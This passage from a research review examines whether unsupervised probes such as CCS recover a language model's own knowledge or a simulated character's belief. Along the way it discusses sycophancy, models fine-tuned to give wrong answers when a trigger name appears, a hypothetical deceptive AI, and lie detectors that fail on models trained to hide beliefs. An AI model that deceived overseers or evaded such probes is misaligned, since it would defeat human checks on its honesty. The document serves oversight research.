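If the label changes some activation by 3 before "Banana" and by 1 before "Shed", the normalised differences are 1 and -1. The two kinds of question end up on opposite sides of zero, which is the pattern CCS and PCA are designed to find. This only requires the label to have a somewhat different effect depending on the word after it. Farquhar and colleagues read the activations at that word, so we should expect some difference. Surprisingly, this difference outweighed the sentiment of the review.

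### Alice's stated opinion

In the next experiment, the distraction is relevant to the question. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and adds that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. It then gives the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Finally, it asks "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is" and one of the two labels.

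On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS probes didn't split between the two this time. The activations again formed two large groups, now divided by Alice's opinion, and each contained smaller groups divided by the actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same problem in every layer of Chinchilla they examined, so using activations from an earlier layer would not have avoided it.

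They describe these probes as reporting a simulated character's opinion, but concede in a footnote that a simpler explanation fits equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" appears in two places in the text, once in Alice's opinion and once as the final label. The label matches Alice's opinion exactly when the two words are the same, so a probe that only detects repetition would score as well on Alice's opinion as one that reads the model's representation of what she thinks.

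The simpler explanation is quite plausible. Predicting text often involves repeating an earlier word, and Halawi and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-J that copy labels from earlier examples. An experiment could separate the two explanations by expressing Alice's opinion without either label, for instance by writing that she watched the film three times or walked out after ten minutes. A probe that only matches label words could not detect her opinion from such a prompt.

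The prompt also allows other explanations of the result. It presents Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, so a model could treat her opinion as evidence about the review. The probe would then report the model's own verdict, influenced by her unreliable testimony. This is hard to believe for plainly enthusiastic or scathing reviews, but many reviews are neither. And since the prompt says that everyone copies Alice, her label may well be the most likely word after "I think it is", so a probe that tracks which label the model predicts would follow her too. Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so we don't know whether the probes did worse than Chinchilla would have done if asked directly.

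Whichever reading is right, the result is bad for CCS as a way of finding the truth, because a probe trained on these texts would give confident answers that are wrong half of the time. But only the first reading implies that the model represents someone's beliefs.

### An opinion the prompt only implies

A third experiment avoids the repeated word. It uses DBpedia, where each question offers two possible topics for a short text. The prompt starts with three examples that Alice has answered. In the ordinary version, she gets all of them right. In the modified version, she gets the one about an album right and the two about companies wrong. The modified prompt describes her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company" even when that would be the usual answer, and adds that she won't say it in the next example either. The text to be classified follows, and the prompt ends with "Alice says"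 and one of the two choices.

Alice's answer to the final question does not appear in the text, so a probe can predict it only by combining what the prompt says about her with the topic of the new text. Farquhar and colleagues chose companies as the topic of half the texts and divided the rest among the other thirteen topics. They used only the other topics to decide which of each probe's two outputs counts as true, then tested the probe on companies. A probe that tracks the truth should be right on both halves, while one that tracks Alice's opinion should be right on the other topics and wrong on companies.

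On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, while the rest gave the correct one. The probes that matched Alice had good accuracy on the other topics, so their errors were specific to the topic she was wrong about. A probe that only compared words couldn't produce this pattern, so this result is the best evidence in the paper that CCS can pick up something like a character's point of view.

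Calling this point of view an opinion is slightly misleading, though, because the probes predicted what Alice would say, not what she believes. She doesn't think that a drinks company is an album. According to the prompt, she gives the wrong answer because she doesn't want to say the right one.

The wording of the contrast pair is also ambiguous. The completed text states that Alice says "Choice 2", which may be true, given the description of her, even when Choice 2 is the wrong topic. In that case, a probe for the truth of the whole text should follow Alice. The same ambiguity arose when researchers asked UnifiedQA for the incorrect answer. The Banana experiment avoids this problem because its texts make a claim about the review itself, but it involves no character. None of the experiments has both a character whose answer the model must work out and a final sentence that is clearly false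 when the probe follows that character.

PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer on companies. Farquhar and colleagues say that these methods were still sensitive to the change, because the plot of the activations shows four clusters that could be divided by either the correct choice or Alice's. The clusters show that a method might have followed Alice's choice here, but PCA and k-means mostly didn't.

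This result also doesn't quite fit the paper's summary that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent. If PCA is a fair guide to prominence, the correct answer was the more prominent feature, yet almost half of the CCS probes found the other one. Depending on its starting weights, a CCS probe seems able to find a rival feature that is only reasonably strong.

### Three prompts for TruthfulQA

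The last prompt experiment adds no rival feature. Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, attached either a true or a false answer to each, and formed a contrast pair by labeling that answer true in one prompt and false in the other. They compared three versions of the prompt. The default version contains only the question and answer. The "literal" version begins with instructions to take each question literally, as one about the real world, and not to fall for common myths. The "professor" version says that a Professor Smith received these instructions.

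On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, did poorly with the default prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts. The professor made little difference, since the literal prompt also helped. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to irrelevant aspects of the prompt. If the methods detected knowledge, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt asks for a literal reading.

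That conclusion seems too strong. The instructions are relevant to TruthfulQA, whose labels depend on reading the questions literally. For example, the question of what happens if you break a mirror has one answer in folklore and another in the real world, and the instructions specify which one is wanted. They came from TruthfulQA's creators, who had found that they also improved models' answers. If the instructions help a model work out which answer counts as correct, a perfect probe's accuracy would improve as well.

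Testing which of the three prompts works best still requires labels. Someone without them has to choose by judgement, and the obvious short prompt would have been the worst choice here.

### Results on the T5 models

The experiments on the two T5 models give a more mixed picture than those on Chinchilla.

| Change to the prompt | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Similar to Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracy; all unsupervised methods near chance on DBpedia | More resistant, but some CCS probes find the word |
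| Alice's stated opinion | Unsupervised methods mostly find her opinion after one mention | They mostly find it after several mentions; CCS splits more |
| Anti-capitalist Alice | No visible effect; CCS is right on about 60% of the other topics and does much better on companies, with either prompt | No visible effect; high accuracy on both halves |
| TruthfulQA prompts | Mostly near chance | Little systematic difference, though k-means does clearly better with the professor |

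The stated opinion is the most reliable distraction. Farquhar and colleagues varied how often the prompt gives Alice's view, from not at all to seven times. The extra sentences state, for example, that the review is clearly positive or that Alice is sure "you" think so too. On Chinchilla and T5-11B, a single mention was enough for the probes to report her opinion. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, so they used five mentions in their main comparison on this model. They suspect that instruction tuning made it more robust. T5-FLAN-XXL started as the same model as T5-11B, so the comparison supports their guess, although it involves only one such pair.

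Repetition doesn't help decide between the explanations, because it both makes Alice's opinion more prominent and gives a word-matching probe more words to match.

The implied opinion had an effect only on Chinchilla. On T5-11B, the probes seem to have learned to recognise companies rather than classify topics, even with the ordinary prompt. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes stayed accurate, although the activations also grouped by whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues think it was partly luck that the grouping by correct answer was more prominent. They thought repeating the explanation of Alice's views might produce the effect on this model too, but didn't try it.

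The evidence that CCS can follow an opinion that has to be inferred comes from one model, one dataset and one prompt. There is much broader evidence that it can follow an opinion stated in the text, but matching words could explain all of those results.

### Why the 2022 prefix could not do this

CCS was robust to the absurd prefix used in 2022, which is compatible with Alice's effect on the probes because the two experiments test different things.

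The 2022 prefix was the same for every question, so normalisation removes any constant shift it causes. In the calculation for "Banana" and "Shed", this is like having a single word, so that d_B and d_S are equal and nothing is left over. The prefix can add noise or make the truth harder to read, but it doesn't give the probe a new way to divide the questions. Alice's stated opinion does, because it is positive for some reviews and negative for others, regardless of their content, and so sorts the questions into two groups unrelated to the correct answers.

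Text that is the same in every prompt can still divide the questions if it affects some of them differently from others. For example, the description of anti-capitalist Alice never changes, but it matters only when the passage in the question is about a company.

CCS could not have revealed a prefix that misled the model about every question. Suppose the 2022 prefix had worked perfectly and UnifiedQA had represented a speaker who gets every answer wrong. The speaker's answers would divide the questions into the same two clusters as the truth, with the labels swapped. Since the 2022 accuracies use whichever labeling scores higher, a probe that followed the speaker would have scored as high as one that followed the truth.

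| Added text | Where the rival answers differ from the truth | Accuracy of a probe that follows them perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prefix with a speaker who is always wrong | On every question | 100%, after choosing the better assignment |
| Anti-capitalist Alice | On companies | 0% on companies and 100% on other topics |
| Alice's stated opinion, chosen at random | On half of the questions | 50% |

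The 2022 experiment could thus detect a prefix that scrambled the truth but not one that reversed it. The probe's high score shows that it still separated right answers from wrong ones, but a probe that followed a consistently wrong speaker would separate them too. An experiment can tell whether a probe follows the truth or a character only if the character is right on some questions and wrong on others, and the experimenter knows which.

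### Other people's beliefs and the user's

The researchers invented Alice, and her views are either random or bluntly explained. A more natural test would use beliefs that a model could recognise from its training. Farquhar and colleagues tried this by writing statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, then looking for CCS probes whose outputs reflected those mistakes. They report in their online post that they mostly found probes with low accuracy that were inconsistent with each other.

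Farquhar and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure. Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, may have been too weak to detect the pattern, their code may have contained a bug, or the probes may not have generalised from the training statements to the ones used to interpret them. The hypothesis may also have been wrong. Most of them still thought it was about 90% to 95% likely to be correct, and one put it at 75%, but all were less confident than before the experiment. The Alice experiments show that CCS follows a character when the prompt makes that character hard to miss, but not whether it would pick up an unannounced group's beliefs in ordinary text. The only test of this that Farquhar and colleagues describe was inconclusive.

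In their later exchange under the post on exclusive ors, Marks and Shah agreed that "true according to Alice" is a far more natural thing for a model to represent than a combination of "true" and "banana". Marks found this somewhat reassuring, because he thought researchers might be able to deal with the relatively few rival features of the first kind, whereas arbitrary combinations would be unmanageable. Shah expected the arbitrary combinations to be weak in practice. He liked linear probes and contrast pairs but said he would basically always train the probes with labels, because he saw no great reason to expect unsupervised methods to do better.

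Alice is a third party in all of these prompts, and the person who asks "What do you think?" offers no view, so the experiments do not test what happens when the opinion belongs to the person asking. Agreement with the user, usually called sycophancy, matters more in practice, because developers train chat models partly on the approval of users and other raters. Chinchilla had no such training, so its response to Alice may be a poor guide to how a chat model represents what its user wants to hear.

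The mathematics dataset mentioned earlier, on which accuracy fell when solutions differed in whether they agreed with the user, is the closest thing to a direct test of CCS on this point. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) suggests that the methods failed because sycophancy is more prominent to a language model than punctuation or grammatical tense, so unsupervised methods are more likely to find it instead of the truth. A more direct test of this hypothesis would run the Alice experiment on a chat model, with the user's opinion in place of Alice's and without repeating the label.

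## Whether this is the human-simulator problem

A probe that follows Alice looks a lot like the human simulator in the vault example, the reporter that gives the answer a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues think the two problems are closely related, and they expect future unsupervised methods to run into the same trouble. They argue that a language model predicts text better if it represents what other people believe, and that those beliefs are roughly consistent, as the model's own knowledge should be. A search for consistent, truth-like features can therefore return somebody else's beliefs instead of the model's.

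### How well the evidence supports each step

Good evidence now supports the first step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on stories in which a character's belief differs from the facts. Probes could separately detect what the character believes and what is true in the story. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, even on tasks the probes weren't trained on. The models therefore seem to use these representations. But the researchers were looking for the character's belief, so the experiments don't show that an unsupervised probe would find it.

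Nobody seems to have tested the second step directly, though simple negation hardly needs a test, since someone who thinks that whales are fish will usually deny that whales are not fish. Stricter kinds of consistency might distinguish one believer's views from another's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the representation of a character's belief changes with irrelevant details of wording, while the representation of the facts is fairly stable. If that holds generally, a probe that had to give the same result across many rewordings would be more likely to find the facts than a character's view of them.

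A stricter test could also exclude the right feature. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model would have mostly coherent probabilities, because even approximating them would take too much computation. A perfectly coherent feature might then be something other than the model's knowledge.

The third step is the least certain. The Alice experiments support it for a character the prompt describes, although matching words could explain most of those results. The search for political groups' mistakes in Chinchilla, which looked for beliefs the prompt doesn't mention, was inconclusive. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared CCS and other methods on a collection of political statements. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt clearly asked for something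 else. That is close to sorting them by which party's supporters would agree, but a model can recognise a left-wing statement without representing what left-wing people believe.

### Labels and prominence

In the original ELK problem, training can select the human simulator because human labels reward it for predicting the labellers' mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a language model trained on people's judgments, where the training doesn't favour the truth over what the questioner believes.

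CCS uses no human labels, so its loss doesn't reward a probe for matching labellers' judgements. By Theorem 1, a probe for Alice's opinion and a probe for the truth can both reach zero loss, so the loss doesn't favour either. CCS finds the probe for Alice's opinion if her opinion is the more prominent feature in the activations.

| | Human simulator in ELK | Probe that follows a character in CCS |
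|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Human labels | Consistency and confidence |
| Why the wrong reporter can win | It predicts the labellers' mistakes | Its feature is easier to find |
| Whose view it gives | The labellers' | That of anyone whose view the activations reflect |
| Where that view is computed | In the language model or in the reporter | In the language model |

The last row counts in favour of CCS. A reporter in the ELK problem may be a large network that learns to work out what a person would conclude, whereas a linear probe can only pick up a conclusion the language model has already reached and stored in a simple form. One commenter on Burns's 2022 essay argued that if models represent truth linearly, reporting it is much simpler than almost any of the dishonest strategies in the ELK report, with or without labels. How simply a model represents truth would then matter more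 than whether the training uses labels. But a model may represent people's beliefs just as simply, because it learns from text people wrote, and their beliefs affected what they wrote more directly than the truth did.

The difference between labels and prominence also affects how easily researchers can catch the error. Anyone can read a film review and see that Alice is wrong about it, so a few dozen ordinary labels would expose a probe that follows her. Labels would not expose the error in the vault, because the labellers are fooled too. The two problems coincide when the prominent feature is a belief that nearly everyone shares, because the labels would then agree with the probe. This is the case in which a CCS probe could fairly be called a human simulator.

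Researchers can also reintroduce labels without noticing. If they choose the prompt or layer with the highest accuracy on questions people have answered, they favour probes that agree with people, including where people are wrong.

### Burns's proposal to list the candidates

Burns raised this problem in his December 2022 essay, where he wrote that the CCS paper had not shown, among other things, that a model's beliefs could be separated from what a human would say. He guessed that models at the time represented only something like what a human would say. He was interested in future models that know things no person knows, and he argued that the two could be separated in those models.

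Burns first had to argue that such a model would represent the truth of a sentence, since it might have knowledge that it never connects to language. Suppose a prompt contains a series of questions too hard for any person, each with its correct answer. A good predictor should predict that the next answer will be correct too, so it has to work out what the correct answer is. Burns thought it might be enough for a prompt to suggest that a truthful and exceptionally knowledgeable author could have written the text. A model that accounts for several possible authors would then have to predict what that one would write.

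The rest of the proposal narrows the search to a choice among a few candidates. Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. When a model reads a random question with an answer, representing whether the answer is true and whether people would think so may help the model. Representing whether Bill Gates would think so would rarely help, unless the prompt mentions him. A modified version of CCS could then list the candidates, perhaps by finding one feature with a low loss, then another low-loss feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

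Choosing one of N candidates takes log₂N bits, or answers to that many yes-no questions. Two candidates need one bit, eight need three and 1,024 need ten. Burns expected one to three bits to be enough usually and thought ten would not be very different. By comparison, labelling a thousand questions by hand takes a thousand bits.

He also suggested ways to supply the missing bits without labels. If the only candidates are the model's view and a human's, researchers can look at questions too hard for people. On these, the feature for the human view should be close to 50/50, because a person wouldn't know the answer, while the feature for the model's view should be confident. CCS's confidence loss penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for both texts, so training on such questions would itself favour the model's view.

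A third candidate might be what a deceptive AI system would say. Burns supposed that the researcher has found both this feature and the honest one but doesn't know which is which. The deceptive system lies exactly where the two disagree and has to keep track of its lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the activations behind the deceptive answers than from those behind the honest ones. He offered this as a rough sketch, and it depends on a simulated liar's activations also encoding where it lies.

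A more immediate problem with the 50/50 test, as another reader pointed out, is that people can be confident and wrong, especially when they think they have seen everything relevant. In the vault example, people watching a picture of the diamond answer that the diamond is there, not "I don't know". The test therefore works on questions where people know they are ignorant, but fails in the case ELK is about.

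### How many truth-like features are there?

Robert Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, doubted that the list would be short. GPT models are good at role-play, so he expected them to capture much of the variety of human opinion. The list might contain hundreds of viewpoints, including superhuman versions of various political ideologies, rather than just a human, an honest AI and a deceptive AI. These viewpoints might disagree in complicated ways, and the majority of them might not be right.

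Huben also points out that the probes' errors make such a list harder to interpret. CCS was wrong on 29% of questions on average. If two probes for the same viewpoint each had that error rate, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 41%, of the questions and could easily be mistaken for probes of two different viewpoints. Huben allows that the model's own knowledge may give a stronger signal than the other viewpoints, and wanted an experiment to check. The 2022 accuracies can't settle this, because they compare the probes with correct answers and nobody measured what the models knew.

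Another reader of Burns's essay argued that the number of candidates could be astronomically large. Suppose a model stores groups of claims along separate directions, such as claims about climate change along one and claims on which American political parties differ along another. Negating a claim reverses its direction. A probe can add the directions together, each with either sign, and every combination is consistent across negation. K groups give 2^K combinations, so with 300 groups it would take 300 bits to identify the right combination, instead of three.

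The same picture reveals a difficulty with listing uncorrelated features. Take four equally large groups of questions, with "Yes" the right answer to half of each, and four probes that are each wrong about one group:

| Probe | Medicine | History | Law | Physics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| B | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| C | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
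| D | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
| Truth | right | right | right | right | 100% |

Any two of the first four agree on exactly half of the questions, so they are uncorrelated. A search that began with A could find B, C and D and then stop, since no other combination of the four groups is uncorrelated with all of them. It would never list the truth, which agrees with each of them on 75% of the questions. (A majority vote among the four would recover it, which is the sort of effect that ensembles of probes rely on.)

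This may be less of a problem in real models. If the sign for each group were arbitrary, a single probe trained on several tasks would often be right on some and wrong on others. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that one probe could work on all his datasets, so the tasks seem to share a direction. He also trained a series of probes at right angles to each other, which is the closest anyone has come to making Burns's list. On UnifiedQA, the first two probes were 92% and 91% accurate, so they must have agreed on at least 83% of the questions. The search had found nearly the same viewpoint twice. But his datasets contained only questions on which people agree and most people are right, so a list made from them would look short in any case.

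Farquhar and colleagues add that a very capable model might also represent the beliefs of non-human agents, such as what another AI system would conclude. It might even represent a copy of itself that is wrong about a single point, because imagining what would follow if one were mistaken is a useful way to reason. Burns's 50/50 test can't rule out these agents, since they would be as confident as the model on questions too hard for people. This argument is about what would be useful to a future system, and no experiment yet supports or contradicts it.

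Part of the disagreement is about which features to count. Burns counts those that a model represents for nearly every question, whatever the prompt, while Farquhar and colleagues also count those that appear only with certain prompts. Alice's opinion is of the second kind, so its effect on the probes doesn't refute Burns, who made an exception for people the prompt mentions. His count is the relevant one if researchers can write neutral prompts. But TruthfulQA showed how much the results depend on the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model's own knowledge might also appear only with the right one. If so, even a complete list of the features for a given prompt could lack the one researchers want.

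One response to Burns's essay avoids choosing between the candidates. To judge whether a plan is safe, researchers could look for any consistent and prominent viewpoint that separates it from plans that are obviously fine, and reject the plan if they find one. In the vault example, this would rule out the hidden theft because the direct translator would flag it, even though a human simulator would approve it. The method would also produce false alarms by rejecting plans that are safe according to the model's own view but would alarm a person. It still requires that the search be able to find the model's own view.

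### The authors' credences and a later review

Farquhar and colleagues had spent a lot of time trying to use CCS to detect deception by comparing a model's statements with the probe's output. In the post about their paper, five of the six authors gave over 95% credence to the claim that CCS is unlikely to help directly in carrying out alignment strategies. They gave about 70% to the same claim about the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

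The first figure is based on theorems and experiments about CCS itself. The second is largely a bet that better methods will also fail to separate the model's knowledge from that of simulated agents, though it leaves a sizeable chance that some such method will be useful. The authors thought a full solution to ELK was between extremely difficult and nearly impossible, but that partial solutions were possible, though hard.

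They also named three results that would change their minds. The first is a demonstration, based on a model's internals, that it stores its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. The second is an unsupervised loss that, by its logic, there is strong reason to expect will find the model's own knowledge. The third is an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found. They thought the third came closest to their disagreement with Burns and colleagues, who in their view had given no evidence that CCS recovers a model's own knowledge rather than a simulated entity's.

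A later reviewer of Burns's essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, shares most of these doubts but is kinder to the research. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail, and credits it with showing that some truth-like feature is linear and prominent on many simple datasets. The reviewer also credits Burns with bringing unsupervised knowledge discovery to a wider audience and trying a simple experiment when others were sceptical. But the reviewer calls the results somewhat overstated, attributes most of the accuracy to the contrast pairs, and in hindsight doesn't consider CCS in its original form a particularly promising way to find out what models know.

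It is well established that the feature is truth-like for those datasets. Whether it is the model's own belief depends partly on what "own belief" means, and neither side defines the term.

### What would make a belief the model's own

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree:

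- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and probability, works for compound sentences, and doesn't change when a sentence is rephrased.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

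CCS searches for only a small part of coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein repeat their earlier argument that even full coherence would not be enough to identify belief. Accuracy isn't enough either, because researchers can only test it on settled questions, where "accepted by the scientific community" gives the same answers as truth. They can't test it on claims about free will or the future of the economy, although those are among the questions on which a model's opinion would be most interesting.

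The requirements distinguish truth from Alice's opinion reasonably well. A feature for her opinion fails accuracy wherever she is wrong, and it fails uniformity if it disappears when the prompt doesn't mention her. A feature for what most educated people believe is much harder to rule out, because those beliefs are accurate on every question researchers can check, fairly coherent, and available for almost any subject.

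The remaining criterion is use, which Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate with someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

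However, showing that a model uses a representation doesn't show whose belief it represents. A model uses its representation of Alice's opinion when it writes her lines, and the experiments with stories found that changing the represented beliefs affected the answers. The test therefore has to be run when nobody has asked for Alice's view. To separate the model's belief from popular belief, the test also has to concern something the model knows and most people get wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein note that no comprehensive tests of use exist, because researchers don't understand well enough how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output.

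Research on role-play bears on whether models keep simulated beliefs apart from their own. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on statements labelled true or false and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. The model played them convincingly, but the scores of falsehoods the figures would have believed rose by only 0.05. This suggests that the model has a feature that stays mostly unchanged while it speaks for someone else, which gives Burns some support.

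But a model's representation of present-day popular opinion would also stay the same while the model plays Aristotle. The result separates the model's view from the character's, but the probes could still be tracking what most people today believe. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

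Probes that work on role-play also may not work on hidden beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to say the opposite of a belief they revealed in their written reasoning. Two of the detectors were probes, and both did much worse on the trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

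All of this assumes that a model has one set of beliefs to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for a single belief by asking models about the same case in 16 ways. For instance, they asked whether a patient should have a kidney test, how likely the patient was to have the disease, and whether to accept a bet on it. For the most capable models, one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the other answers well.

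So capable models can behave as if they held a definite belief about a case, but a model that consistently imitated a human doctor's answers might pass the same test. Smolin and Wilder also found that these beliefs changed considerably as a model reasoned, so the same model could behave as if it held different beliefs in two conversations. They leave open whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to a single conversation or to a role the model is playing. Burns's list assumes that one entry is the model's own view. If beliefs belong to conversations or roles, researchers would first have to decide whose view they wanted.

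## Whether a truth signal survives a false context

A probe can recover the truth only if the activations still contain it. A model that gives false answers because of its context may still represent the right answers internally, or it may represent the false ones as right. The misleading prefix used in 2022 could hardly separate these cases, because most of the models answered as well with it as without it. Later experiments used contexts that do make models answer falsely. Nearly all of them used supervised probes and only two also tested CCS, so they mainly show whether the activations still contain the truth and in what form.

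Most of these experiments report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every false example above every true one gives 0. If researchers decide beforehand which end of the probe's scale counts as true, AUROC can therefore reveal a probe whose scale has reversed, which the 2022 accuracies could not.

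### Models trained to err when a name appears

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer questions in two ways. If the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model answers correctly. If the name is "Bob", it follows a mistaken rule. (This Alice is always right, unlike the one whose opinion misled the probes of Farquhar and colleagues.)

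Bob's rules imitate plausible mistakes. He accepts an arithmetic result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he thinks 34 + 25 is 69. He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Bob is therefore right about some questions and wrong about others, as this kind of test requires.

Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight models on each, producing 96 quirky models. The largest had 12 billion parameters. Most of the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

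In their main test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested it on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. This mimics the ELK problem, where people can label only easy cases. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn either one.

In the middle layers, supervised probes trained on Alice's prompts usually kept giving the correct answer on Bob's prompts, even though the model's output followed Bob. The truth was also almost as easy to read in Bob's contexts as in Alice's. Probes trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 in the final layer, compared with 0.867 on Alice's.

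To compare methods, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts each probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC - floor) / (ceiling - floor)

The ceiling, 0.87 on hard questions, is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The floor, 0.53, is the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them when the name changed, and 75% (an AUROC of 0.79) when the questions were also harder than those used for training.

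### How CCS did on quirky models

The following table gives the share of the gap that several probes recovered on Bob's hard questions, averaged over models and datasets.

| Probe | Trained on | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA baseline | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
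| CCS | All questions, with both names | 15% |
| PCA baseline | All questions, with both names | 36% |

CCS trained only on Alice's easy questions recovered a little over half of the gap, with an AUROC of roughly 0.71. CCS probes that did well on these questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too, and rarely predicted Bob's answers instead. Supervised probes were less predictable, since some that worked perfectly on Alice's questions predicted Bob's answers on his. However, many CCS probes did poorly even on Alice's questions.

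The last two rows matter more for CCS's intended use. Someone who can't label a set of questions would train the probe on those questions, whatever mixture of true and false answers the model gives. When Mallen and colleagues did this, CCS fell to 15%, or an AUROC of about 0.58, even though they used the correct answers to choose which side of the probe counted as true. They conclude that CCS gains nothing directly from being unsupervised. They attribute its strength to a tendency to find features that don't depend on context, and suggest that a supervised method with the same tendency might be even better.

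They don't isolate the cause of the drop, but the results with "Banana" and "Shed" suggest one. With "Alice" in half of the prompts and "Bob" in the rest, a probe may be able to sort the questions by name, as it did by the added word. It could also pick up Bob's answers instead of the truth.

CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when all questions used one template, but none of it (-1%) when the researchers phrased them in ten or more ways. Adding the same closing question about factual correctness to every text raised the figure to 52%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was much steadier, at 87%, 83% and 65% in the same three settings.

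These figures come from fairly early layers. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes switched to tracking the model's output, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing on trusted questions was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule requires labels only for questions that people can answer.

Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA didn't erase the truth signal. The share recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 76% to 69%, while the share recovered by CCS rose from 53% to 58%.

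Two features of the design made it easier for a truth signal to survive. Training taught the model to make Bob's mistakes but also rewarded it for answering correctly as Alice, so it had to keep computing the correct answer. In the addition prompts, the name comes after the sum, so the model processes the sum before it can tell whose answer to give. Training that rewarded false answers in every context might leave a weaker truth signal.

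Other features count unfairly against the probes. The questions in four of the twelve datasets are about what the character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks that a city is in the Northern hemisphere. A probe that follows Bob's opinion is scored as failing there, but it may be giving the correct answer to the question, as with anti-capitalist Alice.

### A factuality direction that flips

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*-style experiments, fine-tuning created the false context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary conversation can have a stronger effect on a probe in Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B.

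They wrote yes-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and put each possible answer in the model's turn. They then trained a supervised linear probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". To measure whether this "factuality" direction still worked in a new context, they used a margin:

margin = Σ [score of the factual answer - score of the non-factual answer]

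The sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means the direction has flipped.

The first context was a short exchange about "opposite day". The user asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question, and the model's scripted replies give it, in one case agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this exchange, the direction separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly. The announcement of opposite day alone weakened the separation, and after two examples the non-factual answers scored higher. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so this prompt had the effect that the 2022 prefix was meant to have.

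Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model treats as the right one to give. Since developers train chat models to answer factually, that answer is usually the true one. The researchers therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day versions of the questions in its training data, labelled with the real answers, to find a direction that this prompt wouldn't reverse.

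The refitted probe still flipped in longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Neither conversation was originally with Gemma; the researchers replayed the text to it and then asked questions.

The margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions through both conversations, but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general facts was still 95.0% after either conversation, but fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions.

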